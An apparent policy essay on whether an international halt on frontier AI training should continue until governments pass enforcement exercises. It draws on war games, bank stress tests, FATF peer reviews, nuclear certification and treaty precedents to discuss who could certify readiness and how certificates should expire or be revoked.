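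Military officials then announced that the exercise had validated every major concept. The command admitted in its final report, which the public did not see for years, that "the end state was scripted". Zenko thinks some constraints were unavoidable and that the exercise was still useful, because the defeated American commander became a strong supporter of testing plans against independent opponents. The military had good reason to restart the game so that troops could train, but it should not have treated the restarted game as a test. If participants fail an AI exercise, its organisers could record the failure and then let everyone carry on practising.

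European bank regulators ran their tests without interfering in them, but left out some of the most important dangers. In July 2010 they calculated how 91 banks would cope with a recession, and only seven failed. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. Four months later Ireland needed an €85 billion rescue, largely because of its banks. In the 2011 tests the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia kept capital worth 10.4% of its risk-weighted assets, about twice the pass mark. Belgium had to nationalise Dexia's Belgian arm that October.

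Dexia depended on short-term loans and owned a lot of southern European government debt. The test measured its capital but did not include a scenario in which lenders refused to renew their loans or a European government defaulted. Including a default would have required European authorities to plan publicly for one by a member state. Organisers of an AI exercise might be equally reluctant to write a scenario in which a close ally cheats.

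Scoring countries without an exercise has not worked much better. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, ranked the United States first and Britain second among 195 countries for pandemic preparedness. Both later had higher COVID-19 death rates than many lower-ranked countries. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) studied 177 countries and found no meaningful link between such scores and infection or fatality rates, but found fewer infections in countries whose people trusted the government and each other. Ledesma and colleagues (2023), however, found fewer excess deaths in countries with higher scores, after adjusting for age and for deaths that governments had missed. The scores may measure something useful, but they were a poor guide to which governments would act well.

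### When exercises helped

Some of the same exercises improved the response that followed. After Cygnus, British officials drafted an emergency pandemic bill. It became the basis of the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within a week of its introduction in March 2020. A draft law for stopping AI training could save time in the same way, though a law that took a week to pass would still come too late to stop a 2.9-day run.

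The Hurricane Pam exercise also helped the response to Katrina. Medical teams used the triage sites that planners had designed in its workshops, and the Senate inquiry concluded that the exercise improved the response. State and local officials made the same argument in Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006). They had an interest in defending their work, but the use of the triage sites supports their claim.

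South Korea was luckier with its timing. In December 2019, its disease-control officials discussed an imaginary family who had returned from China with an unknown pneumonia, and worked out how to identify the cause. They used the method weeks later. But the country had also expanded its laboratories after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, so the exercise only partly explains its fast testing.

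The US Navy's experience in Vietnam is a better comparison. In the early years of the war, its fighter pilots shot down about 2.4 enemy aircraft for each one they lost in air combat. In 1969 the Navy opened the school now known as Topgun, where instructors imitated enemy pilots and reviewed every practice fight with the students. In the last years of the war the Navy's ratio was about 12 to 1, while the Air Force, which had no such school, stayed at about 2 to 1. The Navy had also improved its missiles, so training cannot explain the whole difference.

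Reviewing mistakes also seems to help in other settings. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined results from 46 samples of teams and individuals and found that those who held debriefs performed about 25% better on average than those who did not. Topgun students could use what they had learned in the next practice fight, but agencies that wait years between exercises may lose the people who learned from the last one.

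Lurie (2021) told the Senate that lessons from earlier emergencies had steadily improved American plans and helped in later crises. She had led federal health preparedness under President Obama, so she was partly judging her own work. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry also thinks exercises are worthwhile, provided governments hold them regularly and let outside experts challenge the plans. It recommends that governments publish a report within three months of each exercise and, within six months, produce an action plan that names who will make each correction.

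But publication can make participants less honest. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, list concerns about liability among the barriers to useful after-action reports. Officials might admit more if governments published the result and the list of corrections but kept individual mistakes confidential.

### Would leaders accept the cost?

Signing a mock order has no real consequences for ministers, so it does not show that they would punish a real partner or rival. They may also sign to look firm in front of a rival's observers. A refusal is more informative, because a minister who will not sign even a mock order against an ally's company is unlikely to sign a real one.

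In Syria, American forces were ready to strike under two presidents who made different choices. President Obama warned in 2012 that using chemical weapons would cross a "red line". A year later, a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people, by the American estimate. Warships were in position, but Obama asked Congress to approve a strike and then accepted a deal in which Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons. After another sarin attack in April 2017, President Trump ordered a missile strike within three days. An exercise in 2013 could have shown that the missiles worked, but not what either president would decide. Evidence about one leader's willingness to act is also much less useful once another takes office.

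Past enforcement is better evidence than a promise because the enforcer has already accepted the consequences of acting. The June 2026 order against Anthropic shows that Washington will act quickly against an American company it is already fighting in court. The order provides little evidence of how Washington would treat a company it favours, or whether Beijing would act against a Chinese company.

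Governments could build a more useful record by recording how they handle small violations during the halt. Some companies would probably break the MIRI draft's rules on reporting training runs and moving chips. Each government could publish how many breaches it found, how quickly it acted and whom it penalised. Fining a major military supplier for moving chips without notice would be modest evidence that a government is willing to enforce the rules, though it wouldn't show that the same government would risk a trade war.

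Preparing for retaliation is another sign of intent. A government that has stockpiled rare-earth metals or found other suppliers has already spent money on protection it would need if it punished China. But it may have done so for other reasons, and having a stockpile does not oblige it to act.

Automatic penalties rely less on political courage, but leaders can still find ways around them, as they have with the European Union's limits on government deficits. In 2003 finance ministers suspended proceedings against France and Germany, which had broken the rules. The EU later changed the procedure so that a proposed fine on a euro country would stand unless a large majority of governments voted against it. When Spain and Portugal broke the rules in 2016, the European Commission proposed fines of zero and the ministers agreed, and no euro country has ever paid a fine for an excessive deficit.

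An AI agreement could close that gap by fixing the size of the penalty as well as its trigger. Observers could then check whether any leader still had the power to reduce or cancel the penalty, which is much easier than predicting whether a leader would be brave enough to impose it.

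## Who could certify that enforcement is ready?

If governments can raise the training limit only after enforcement passes a test, somebody has to decide whether the test was good enough. Companies and governments that want to resume training will push for approval, while a government that benefits from the halt may push against it.

A certifier needs to understand both AI training and enforcement, be free to give an unwelcome answer, and see evidence that governments keep secret. The United States and China must also believe its answer. The table gives an illustrative judgement of six candidates.

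| Certifier | Knowledge | Independence | Access to secrets | Would a rival believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each government, for itself | High | Low | Full | Rarely |
| Peer governments | Fairly high | Mixed, because they may trade favours | Limited | Often |
| The treaty's technical body | High, with the right staff | Depends on who appoints and pays it | Whatever members share | Often |
| Rival powers, judging each other | High | No reason to flatter, but possibly hostile | Little | A pass yes, a failure perhaps not |
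| National legislatures | Low without expert staff | Depends on the strength of the opposition | Partial | Rarely |
| Outside experts | High on AI, lower on enforcement | Depends on their contracts | By permission | Depends on who chose them |

### Governments judging themselves

The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon in a test since 1992, so it needs another way to know that its weapons still work. It has assessed them every year since the mid-1990s. By law, the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of the nuclear forces each report whether the weapons are safe and reliable, and whether the country needs to resume testing. The directors must also have "red teams" of experts challenge their conclusions. The Secretaries of Energy and Defense can add comments, but they must pass the reports to the president unchanged, and the president must send them to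 Congress.

An AI version could have the heads of the inspectorate, the police and the sanctions office each sign a separate letter that no minister could edit. Separate letters would make it harder to hide one official's doubts than a single agreed report would. But the American laboratories designed the weapons they assess, and their reports are secret. A rival government would have little reason to rely on a similar letter about AI enforcement.

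The process is more political when the president makes the finding. From 1985, the Pressler Amendment barred most American aid to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and Bush made that certification through 1989, despite growing evidence of a weapons programme. During most of that time, the United States was sending arms through Pakistan to fighters resisting the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Bush refused to certify in October 1990, twenty months after the last Soviet troops left. Pakistan's programme had also advanced by then, so the Soviet withdrawal may not fully explain his refusal.

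A president can also refuse to certify for political reasons. A 2015 law required the president to tell Congress every 90 days whether Iran was carrying out the nuclear deal, and whether relief from sanctions was still "appropriate and proportionate". The Trump administration certified both points twice in 2017. In October Trump refused, although IAEA inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the deal's limits. He based his refusal on whether the relief was proportionate, which inspectors could not determine. A president would have less room to refuse for political reasons under a standard such as "the chips stopped within seven days of the alarm".

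### Peer review by invitation

The IAEA sends teams of foreign experts to review how countries protect nuclear material from theft and sabotage. According to the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)*, 60 countries had hosted 100 of these missions by September 2023. NEI Magazine reports that a seven-person team that visited Zimbabwe had a leader from Côte d'Ivoire, experts from Canada, Egypt, Türkiye, the United States and Zambia, and one IAEA staff member.

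The host government controls much of the process. It asks for the mission, chooses which subjects the team will review, and confirms the team's members. The visit lasts about two weeks. Because the team is there to advise rather than inspect, it generally takes the host's information at face value. The host receives a confidential report about two months later, while the public gets a press release. The host decides whether to invite a follow-up mission after three or four years.

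These terms make the missions easy to accept. The United States hosted one in 2013 and China in 2017. The missions can also lead to changes, as in Finland, which has hosted three and used the findings of the latest in revising its nuclear law. But a government that can choose the subject, approve the reviewers and keep the report secret can easily avoid embarrassment. The Stanley Center's *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews* (2016) proposed making the missions a general and lasting system, linked to the checks that national regulators already make. A similar service would be useful before an AI enforcement exercise, when officials need candid advice, but a favorable press release should not count as certification that enforcement is ready.

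### Peer review with consequences

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. It rates whether a country has the right laws and, separately, whether they work.

Under FATF's (2022) procedures for its current round of evaluations, the country bears the burden of proof. A team of five or six experts, mostly from other member governments, studies the evidence, visits the country and drafts a report. The experts must disclose conflicts of interest, and reviewers from other countries check their draft. The full membership then discusses it and can change it only by consensus, so a country cannot soften a finding just by objecting.

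The effectiveness ratings cover eleven outcomes. RUSI's *Assessing the Global Response to Proliferation Financing*, a study by a British defence think tank, gives the scale:

| Rating | How far the country achieves the outcome | Improvements it needs |
|---|---|---|
| High | To a very large extent | Minor |
| Substantial | To a large extent | Moderate |
| Moderate | To some extent | Major |
| Low | Negligibly or not at all | Fundamental |

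One outcome is especially relevant to AI enforcement because it concerns UN financial sanctions against weapons programmes. WorldECR (2025) reports that 46% of countries complied only partly or not at all with the rule requiring these sanctions, so about 54% had laws that were at least largely adequate. Yet only 16% of countries achieved high or substantial effectiveness, according to FATF (2025). A certifier that checked only statutes would therefore pass many countries that could not enforce them effectively.

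Countries did not seem to learn much from each other's evaluations either. In its earlier study, RUSI found that countries assessed later did no better than those assessed first, even though they could read the published reports. Half of the countries had the lowest effectiveness rating and only two had the highest. RUSI cautions that the ratings may miss improvements countries made afterwards.

The current rules (FATF 2022, amended June 2026) give countries three years to correct weaknesses found in an evaluation. If a country fails to do so, it automatically faces further measures, which can include public criticism. FATF can put countries with more serious problems on a "grey list" for increased monitoring. Bosnia and Herzegovina's evaluators finished their report in December 2024, and the country was on the list by June 2026.

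Getting off the FATF grey list requires more than paperwork. Monaco had been on the list since June 2024 (NEWS.MC, *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*, 2026). Two years later its reforms received a preliminary pass, but assessors still had to check them on site (Tanti, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*, 2026). Monaco left the list on 30 October (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026). The US Treasury told American banks to consider the change when they reviewed their policies. An AI certifier could follow the same order, examining the laws and plans first and then watching an exercise before approving a higher limit.

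FATF has had more trouble acting against a powerful country. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but its members have not agreed to blacklist Russia, despite Ukraine's repeated requests. In October 2026 the blacklist still contained only Iran, North Korea and Burma. China and the United States would be even harder to penalise.

#### A certificate earned in an exercise

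Earthquake rescue has a system closer to the one an AI agreement would need. National rescue teams can ask the International Search and Rescue Advisory Group, a UN-supported network, to classify them. Experts from other countries watch a team work through a simulated disaster, which lasts 36 hours for the most capable class. They check its work against a published checklist and can refuse the classification. A successful team must repeat the process every five years.

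The classification helps a government decide which foreign rescue teams to admit after an earthquake. It works partly because everyone wants those teams to be competent. Governments certifying AI enforcement might prefer an easy test, so they would need to keep the assessed country from choosing the scenario or the assessors.

### Rivals judging each other

A rival government has little reason to exaggerate how well another country can enforce the rules. If Chinese observers agreed that American officials had stopped a practice training run in time, few people would suspect the observers of favouring the United States.

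Scher and colleagues cite American and Soviet nuclear treaties as precedents for letting each side check the other. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles within about three years, with inspectors from the other side present. Mutual inspection helped much less once they disagreed. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violating the treaty too. The treaty had no neutral body to settle the dispute, and the United States left in 2019.

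A rival could also fail the other side dishonestly, to keep it from training or to win a concession elsewhere. Observers could make this harder by recording the times and meter readings that both governments had agreed to use. Both sides would then have the same numbers, though they might still dispute whether the scenario was realistic.

China may refuse to let foreign observers in at all. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model parameters and training processes. It might accept observers at an enforcement exercise more easily, because they would mainly need to see the order arrive and the chips stop.

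### Legislatures and outside experts

A legislature can demand documents, question officials in private and withhold money until they correct a failure. It can also employ investigators with the time to watch an exercise, as Congress did when the Government Accountability Office found weaknesses in the mock attacks on nuclear plants. These investigators would be more useful than a vote on the certificate.

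The 2015 vote on the Iran deal shows why. Congress had 60 days to review the agreement. Every Republican senator and only four Democrats voted to advance a resolution rejecting it, for a total of 58 votes, two fewer than they needed. The senators had access to the same intelligence, so the result reflects party loyalty more than the quality of the inspections. Certification by China's legislature would carry even less weight abroad, since that legislature hardly ever opposes the Communist Party's leaders.

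Outside experts can be less partisan, but they depend on others for access. Two agreements from late 2026 show what terms they can negotiate. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes similar terms at OpenAI, where four organisations publish independently but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

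METR soon used its access to judge how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its conclusion, including its view that an earlier Anthropic report had understated the acceleration. Readers got an independent opinion but could not check much of the reasoning behind it.

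Governments would probably want to remove even more from a report on enforcement, to protect their intelligence sources. A second group of experts with security clearances could read the full version and state publicly whether the redactions hid anything that contradicted the conclusion. The experts would also need the right to publish by a fixed date. Otherwise, a government could request delays until after it had raised the training limit.

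National AI security institutes are another possible source of experts. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to make these institutes public authorities with a formal role in responding to crises. That would give their staff valuable experience but disqualify them from certifying the response, since they would be part of it.

### When the certifier has something to gain

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a conflict of interest can damage a respected certificate. Before the aircraft entered service in 2017, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system repeatedly pushed their noses down. FAA officials had not fully understood the system when they approved it.

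China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the United States did. The FAA cleared a corrected version in November 2020, but Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023. Trade disputes may have lengthened the delay. Still, regulators that had once largely accepted the FAA's judgement now wanted to judge the aircraft's safety themselves.

The Coalition Technical Body in the MIRI draft is the obvious organisation to assess readiness, but it would also coordinate the inspections, which are part of the response. If inspectors arrived late, its staff might blame the host country's visas when their own planning caused the delay. Someone else should therefore assess the inspectors, though the technical body could reasonably assess a government's lawyers and police.

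The technical body would also depend on the two governments it was judging. The US-China Executive Council would appoint its director-general to a four-year term, renewable once, and would set and pay its budget. The council acts by consensus, so Washington could not dismiss a director-general for ruling that an American exercise had failed unless Beijing agreed. But Washington could by itself block the director-general's renewal or the next budget. A single, longer term and a budget fixed several years ahead would reduce this pressure.

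The council would make the final decision, although its two members, the United States and China, would be both the main enforcers and the most likely serious violators. Either could veto a certificate if it thought the other's enforcement was weak, which would give some protection against a false one. The vetoes would not help if both governments wanted to resume training, because each might then overlook the other's poor performance in return for the same favour. Other countries would share the danger but have no vote, although the draft lets the council invite some of them to its debates.

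One remedy is to publish the assessors' finding before the council meets. The council could still overrule the finding, but it would have to do so publicly. The draft already lets the director-general release detailed results of AI model tests when this may be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. Governments could extend that right to readiness findings. They would have to exempt these releases from the veto that each council member holds over the technical body's decisions, or a country that failed the assessment could try to suppress the finding.

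A mixed panel would also make a private bargain harder. For example, the United States and China could each choose three assessors, and countries outside the council could choose another three. Six of the nine would have to agree that the response passed, including at least one chosen by the other countries. Those two could not then pass each other without outside support, and neither could block the finding alone. The council would receive the panel's report and any written dissent.

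### What should the certificate specify?

A certificate should name the violation that the country has shown it can stop, because a general declaration that the country is "ready" would be difficult to apply and could easily be misused. In the earlier worked example, a run of 10^25 FLOP took about 14.6 days on 20,000 H100 chips. A suitable standard might require officials to stop such a run within seven days of an alarm. With 40,000 chips, the same run would take about 7.3 days, so analysts would have to detect it within about seven hours of its start. The certificate should therefore state the largest cluster that it covers.

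The standard also needs a rule for unfinished preparations. FATF normally counts only laws that are in force by its deadline. A certifier of AI enforcement could apply the same rule to inspectors' visas, sanctions orders and contracts with outside technicians, giving no credit for promises to complete them later.

While nobody knows how dangerous the next models would be, requiring both superpowers to approve the certificate is safer than letting the panel's finding take effect unless both object. Under the second rule, training might resume despite a well-founded warning from one of them. Requiring both approvals does mean that either country could keep the limit low for reasons unrelated to enforcement, but a country that blocked a favourable finding could at least be required to publish its reasons.

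Governments could publish the standard, the date, the outcome of every exercise, including failures, and any dissent, while keeping detection methods and the location of weak points secret. Under FATF rules, a country that does not allow timely publication of its evaluation becomes subject to special review. An AI agreement could similarly discourage governments from hiding bad results by counting an unpublished finding as a failure.

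#### Expiry

The American nuclear assessment is annual, rescue teams keep their classification for five years, and FATF's current evaluation cycle lasts six. Six years would be far too long for AI, because at the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues use, a training run at the end of that period could match one 729 times larger at the start. A certificate that lasted a year would have to cover only a threefold change. It should also expire whenever governments raise the limit or the largest available cluster becomes larger than the one in the standard.

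With an expiry date, the limit returns to its previous level unless the country passes again, so nobody has to accuse anyone. But a government could slow its rival by delaying the next exercise until the certificate ran out. The agreement could let the panel extend the certificate once, for perhaps 60 days, if the assessed country was not responsible for the delay.

#### Revocation

Some events should end a certificate early. FATF can reopen a country's rating if its compliance falls significantly, and gives as examples the repeal of an important law and a court ruling that weakens officials' powers. For AI enforcement, the list could also include a failed surprise drill, a vacancy in the office that signs stop orders, or a real violation that officials stopped too late. Most of these events are easy to observe, which leaves less room to dispute whether they happened.

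The MIRI draft would make revocation hard to sustain. If the director-general lowered the training limit, the country that had lost its certificate could use its veto to keep the change from lasting more than 30 days. Negotiators could change the rule so that the lower limit stayed in place until both council members agreed to lift it or the country passed a new exercise.

They would also have to decide what happens to approved training runs already in progress. A company might lose hundreds of millions of dollars if it had to abandon a run because its government had failed a drill. Inspectors could instead have the company pause the run, save the model and place the copy under seal until the country regained its certificate.

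## Should training stay halted until enforcement passes a test?

Most plans for ending a halt would test whether AI has become safer, rather than whether governments could stop a violator. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), for example, proposes that developers who stop work on a dangerous model should resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares seven ways to handle the end of an agreement, none of which is an enforcement test.

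Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China agree on a training limit but cannot switch off each other's chips. Their main reason not to cheat is then fear for their reputations.

### How earlier treaties end

Finke looked at arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Paris climate agreement of 2015. None states the conditions under which the whole agreement would end. They mostly set a duration or let members leave after giving notice. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 by giving notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many members still do not recognise it.

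Negotiators of an AI agreement would therefore have little to copy. Finke suggests judging a possible condition by four qualities, in this order of importance:

- **accuracy:** whether it shows that the risks have really fallen, even when companies or governments try to game it;
- **sovereignty:** whether it leaves countries enough control over their own affairs, including a plausible way out;
- **verifiability:** whether everyone can tell that someone has met it;
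- **precedent:** whether something similar has worked before.

The table gives Finke's grades for five conditions. The last row is an illustrative addition and not Finke's.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
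| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety research and society's resilience | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A passed enforcement exercise | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |

An enforcement exercise rates low on accuracy as a measure of safety, because officials could stop every forbidden run and an approved run could still produce a dangerous model. Observers can time a shutdown, but they may disagree about whether the scenario was realistic. A government could improve its own response, but it would have to let foreigners judge the result. The nearest precedent is the test-ban treaty's readiness clause, which covers only verification.

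Governments should therefore use the exercise alongside progress in safety research, not as their only condition.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. Finke adapts this from the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed countries to research on the ozone layer and led to binding limits two years later. In the AI version, the limits would apply from the start, and the parties would decide the conditions for raising them later.

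The new organisation could add an enforcement exercise to its conditions. But Finke would let a country leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Four months is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members could respond if an outsider started building one. A government that failed the exercise might claim extraordinary events and leave, and the test would then delay it by only four months.

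### Why wait for a pass?

Resuming training would make enforcement harder. During the halt, inspectors mainly have to distinguish large training runs from the everyday use of existing models. Afterwards, they would also have to distinguish approved training from forbidden training. If a data centre ran at full power for a month, for example, they would have to determine whether it was doing only the training its permit allowed.

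Governments would also have less time to respond. *AI breakout time*, an essay published in September 2026, argues that each new model helps researchers build the next one faster, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous system would take less time than the fifth before it. Its central idea comes from the 2015 Iran deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The essay proposes capping AI at a level from which a skilled violator would need an estimated two to three years to reach a dangerous one. Because such estimates are uncertain, the real figure might be only one year.

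The effect appears even without faster research, because a violator can start training a model lawfully and then continue past the limit. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 10^26 FLOP, a hypothetical figure because nobody knows the real one. Reaching it would take 100,000 chips about 29 days. The table shows how much of that time would remain once the run passed the limit.

| Training limit | Share of the training that is lawful | Days from the limit to the danger point |
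|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1% | 28.7 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10% | 26.1 |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 50% | 14.5 |
| 8 × 10^25 FLOP | 80% | 5.8 |

Governments lose less than three days with the first tenfold increase. At the highest limit in the table, the MIRI draft's six-day procedure would be too slow even if somebody raised the alarm immediately.

Waiting would also give companies that want to train a strong reason to help fix a slow shutdown procedure, since they couldn't resume until it was fixed. Once they were training again, they would have more to lose if officials found a flaw.

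### Enforcement must work during the halt too

The most serious objection is that a test at the end of the halt comes too late. If officials failed it in the fifth year, the world might have gone unprotected for five years. Extending the halt would then keep law-abiding developers idle while any secret project continued.

Governments could answer much of this by holding the first exercise on the first day of the halt. A failure would lead to fixes, such as more inspectors or a lower limit on undeclared chips. Early results might well be poor, since *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of a proposed US-China agreement, expects enforcement to be weak when such a deal starts and considerably stronger later. Officials would repeat the exercise throughout the halt and face a harder version before the limit rose.

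They could start even earlier. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recommends joint technical tests before governments settle into negotiating positions. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the nuclear test-ban treaty's verification system. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies also asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI if that became necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

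Early testing does not fully remove the objection. If intelligence agencies found a secret project that nobody could stop, continuing the halt would not protect anyone from it. Governments would have to decide whether resuming their own training would make them safer or add a second danger. A failed drill, by contrast, reveals a weakness without showing that anyone has exploited it.

### Could governments abuse the condition?

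A country with the best AI might fail the test on purpose to preserve its lead. So might a country that was secretly training while its rivals waited. Finke expects some groups to try to meet a condition for ending the halt regardless of its purpose, and others to try to keep the halt after AI has become safe.

One remedy is to raise each country's limit separately, so that a country that failed would hold back only itself. But the United States and China would each be very unlikely to accept a halt at home while the other trained. A milder penalty would be to send extra inspectors to the country that failed, at its own expense, until it passed.

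Opponents of resumption could also keep demanding a harder test. Daley illustrates this with the early 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, not a technical calculation. The two sides never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year still allowed underground tests. Negotiators of an AI halt could reduce this risk by fixing the pass mark before the halt began and requiring tested evidence for any change.

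Daley would have a trusted panel keep the methods secret, so that the results don't help violators, but release its conclusions and the range of uncertainty. A government that fears spying might still restrict the panel's access, which would leave more doubt and lead its rival to demand even more access.

Readiness also fades, so a pass can justify the next increase in the limit but not every later one.

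Finally, a difficult exit may discourage governments from joining. Finke points out that countries prefer agreements they can leave if their view of AI changes. This is a good reason to publish the test beforehand and set a deadline for holding it, so governments know what they are agreeing to.

### Does a long halt weaken control?

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett, who works at MIRI, focuses mainly on what might happen before a halt, but several dangers would continue during one. Researchers might keep improving algorithms in secret or move to countries that refuse inspections. They might also learn to train one model across many small clusters, each of which is legal.

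Estimates suggest that algorithmic progress has cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of between three and sixty each year. If restrictions on research slowed this to 1.5-fold a year, a training run five years into the halt could still match one 7.6 times its size from the start. Inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller clusters. Barnett thinks the approach would probably fail if a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model.

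The risk that algorithms will improve during the halt is a poor reason to end it early. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, unlike weak enforcement, so a government that waited years to perfect its enforcement could lose something it could not recover. But Barnett also lists the development of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and resumed training would make that more likely.

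The halt could also collapse for political reasons. In a scenario called AI 2040, the AI Futures Project, a research group, proposes that the United States and China pause training and then resume it under a joint system in which companies must share their algorithms. The group thinks a longer stop would plausibly collapse within about a decade and lead to another dangerous race, according to *A short summary of AI 2040*. It acknowledges that a longer stop would be better if the deal were stable and more capable AI did little to help safety research.

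Plan A puts the chance that its own deal dissolves or badly degrades by 2040 at about 50%. It gives only about a 10% chance that a secret project would by then have built, undetected, AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Both estimates, quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, are guesses about an imagined future. If they are roughly right, governments should worry at least as much about keeping countries in the agreement as about catching them cheating.

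### Other ways to resume

A fixed end date is the simplest alternative, because nobody can dispute whether the date has arrived. But training would resume even if enforcement had just failed. Finke adds that developers who expected the halt to end could prepare for a surge, and that the deadline would attract lobbying. Extending the deadline would not guarantee stability either. In early 2021 the United States and Russia extended the New START nuclear treaty by five years, days before it was due to expire, but Russia suspended its participation before the extension ended.

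Governments could instead raise the limit in stages and hold a test before each increase. In the example above, a response that took 20 days would be fast enough at a limit of 10^25 FLOP but too slow at 5 × 10^25. A single test at the start would miss this. But every stage gives opponents another chance to block progress.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes staged resumption with a different limit, on how companies divide their computing power. During a temporary pause, American companies would use all of it to serve outside customers. Later, they might have to reserve 70% for customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Auditors inside the companies would check the shares, and officials would adjust them as they measured the models' abilities. A government could require an enforcement exercise before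 changing these shares too.

Under automatic reversal, the limit would fall again if officials failed a later test. *AI breakout time* also calls for a permitted level that can be lowered, for instance after someone leaks a more efficient training method. Governments would then order the destruction of models above the new level. Barnett regards this as an unsolved problem, because nobody can prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Reversal can therefore stop new training but cannot reliably eliminate the models companies trained in the meantime.

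AI 2040 proposes making reversal more forceful by putting each country's chips within its rival's reach. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its in Mongolia. If the deal ended, each country would be expected to destroy its own chips before the other could seize them. This would slow further training, but copies of finished models could survive elsewhere.

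Staged increases with a test before each one look like the best of these options if the steps are small. Governments could also keep the first models from each stage inside monitored buildings until officials passed another test. That would make reversing an increase more useful, although Barnett warns that developers can extract models from secure hardware more easily than outsiders can.

### Those who oppose any halt

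Some critics see no need for a halt, however good the enforcement test. Timothy B. Lee finds the AI 2040 scenario implausible and does not accept that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Other sceptics think superintelligence is too distant to justify slowing down.

President Trump objects on grounds of competition and national control. He wrote, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" in a post quoted in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026). He also said that the only guardrail the country needs is a strong and smart president. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, has called the companies' slowdown proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit.

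Chinese critics make a similar charge against the United States. In *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times, technology analyst Zhang Xiaorong argues that American companies want to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for others. Liu Dian of Fudan University adds that established companies can afford more testing and audits, while newcomers would struggle. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the debate as "fear-mongering".

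That position could change. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer expects that Beijing may reconsider if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in December that a temporary halt might be worth considering if other major countries joined, but he doubted it could last (EconoTimes, *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*).

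An enforcement test could make the Chinese objection stronger or weaker. If American experts wrote the standard, Chinese officials could reasonably see it as another barrier. They would have less reason to see it that way if they helped write the standard and could watch American officials take the same test.
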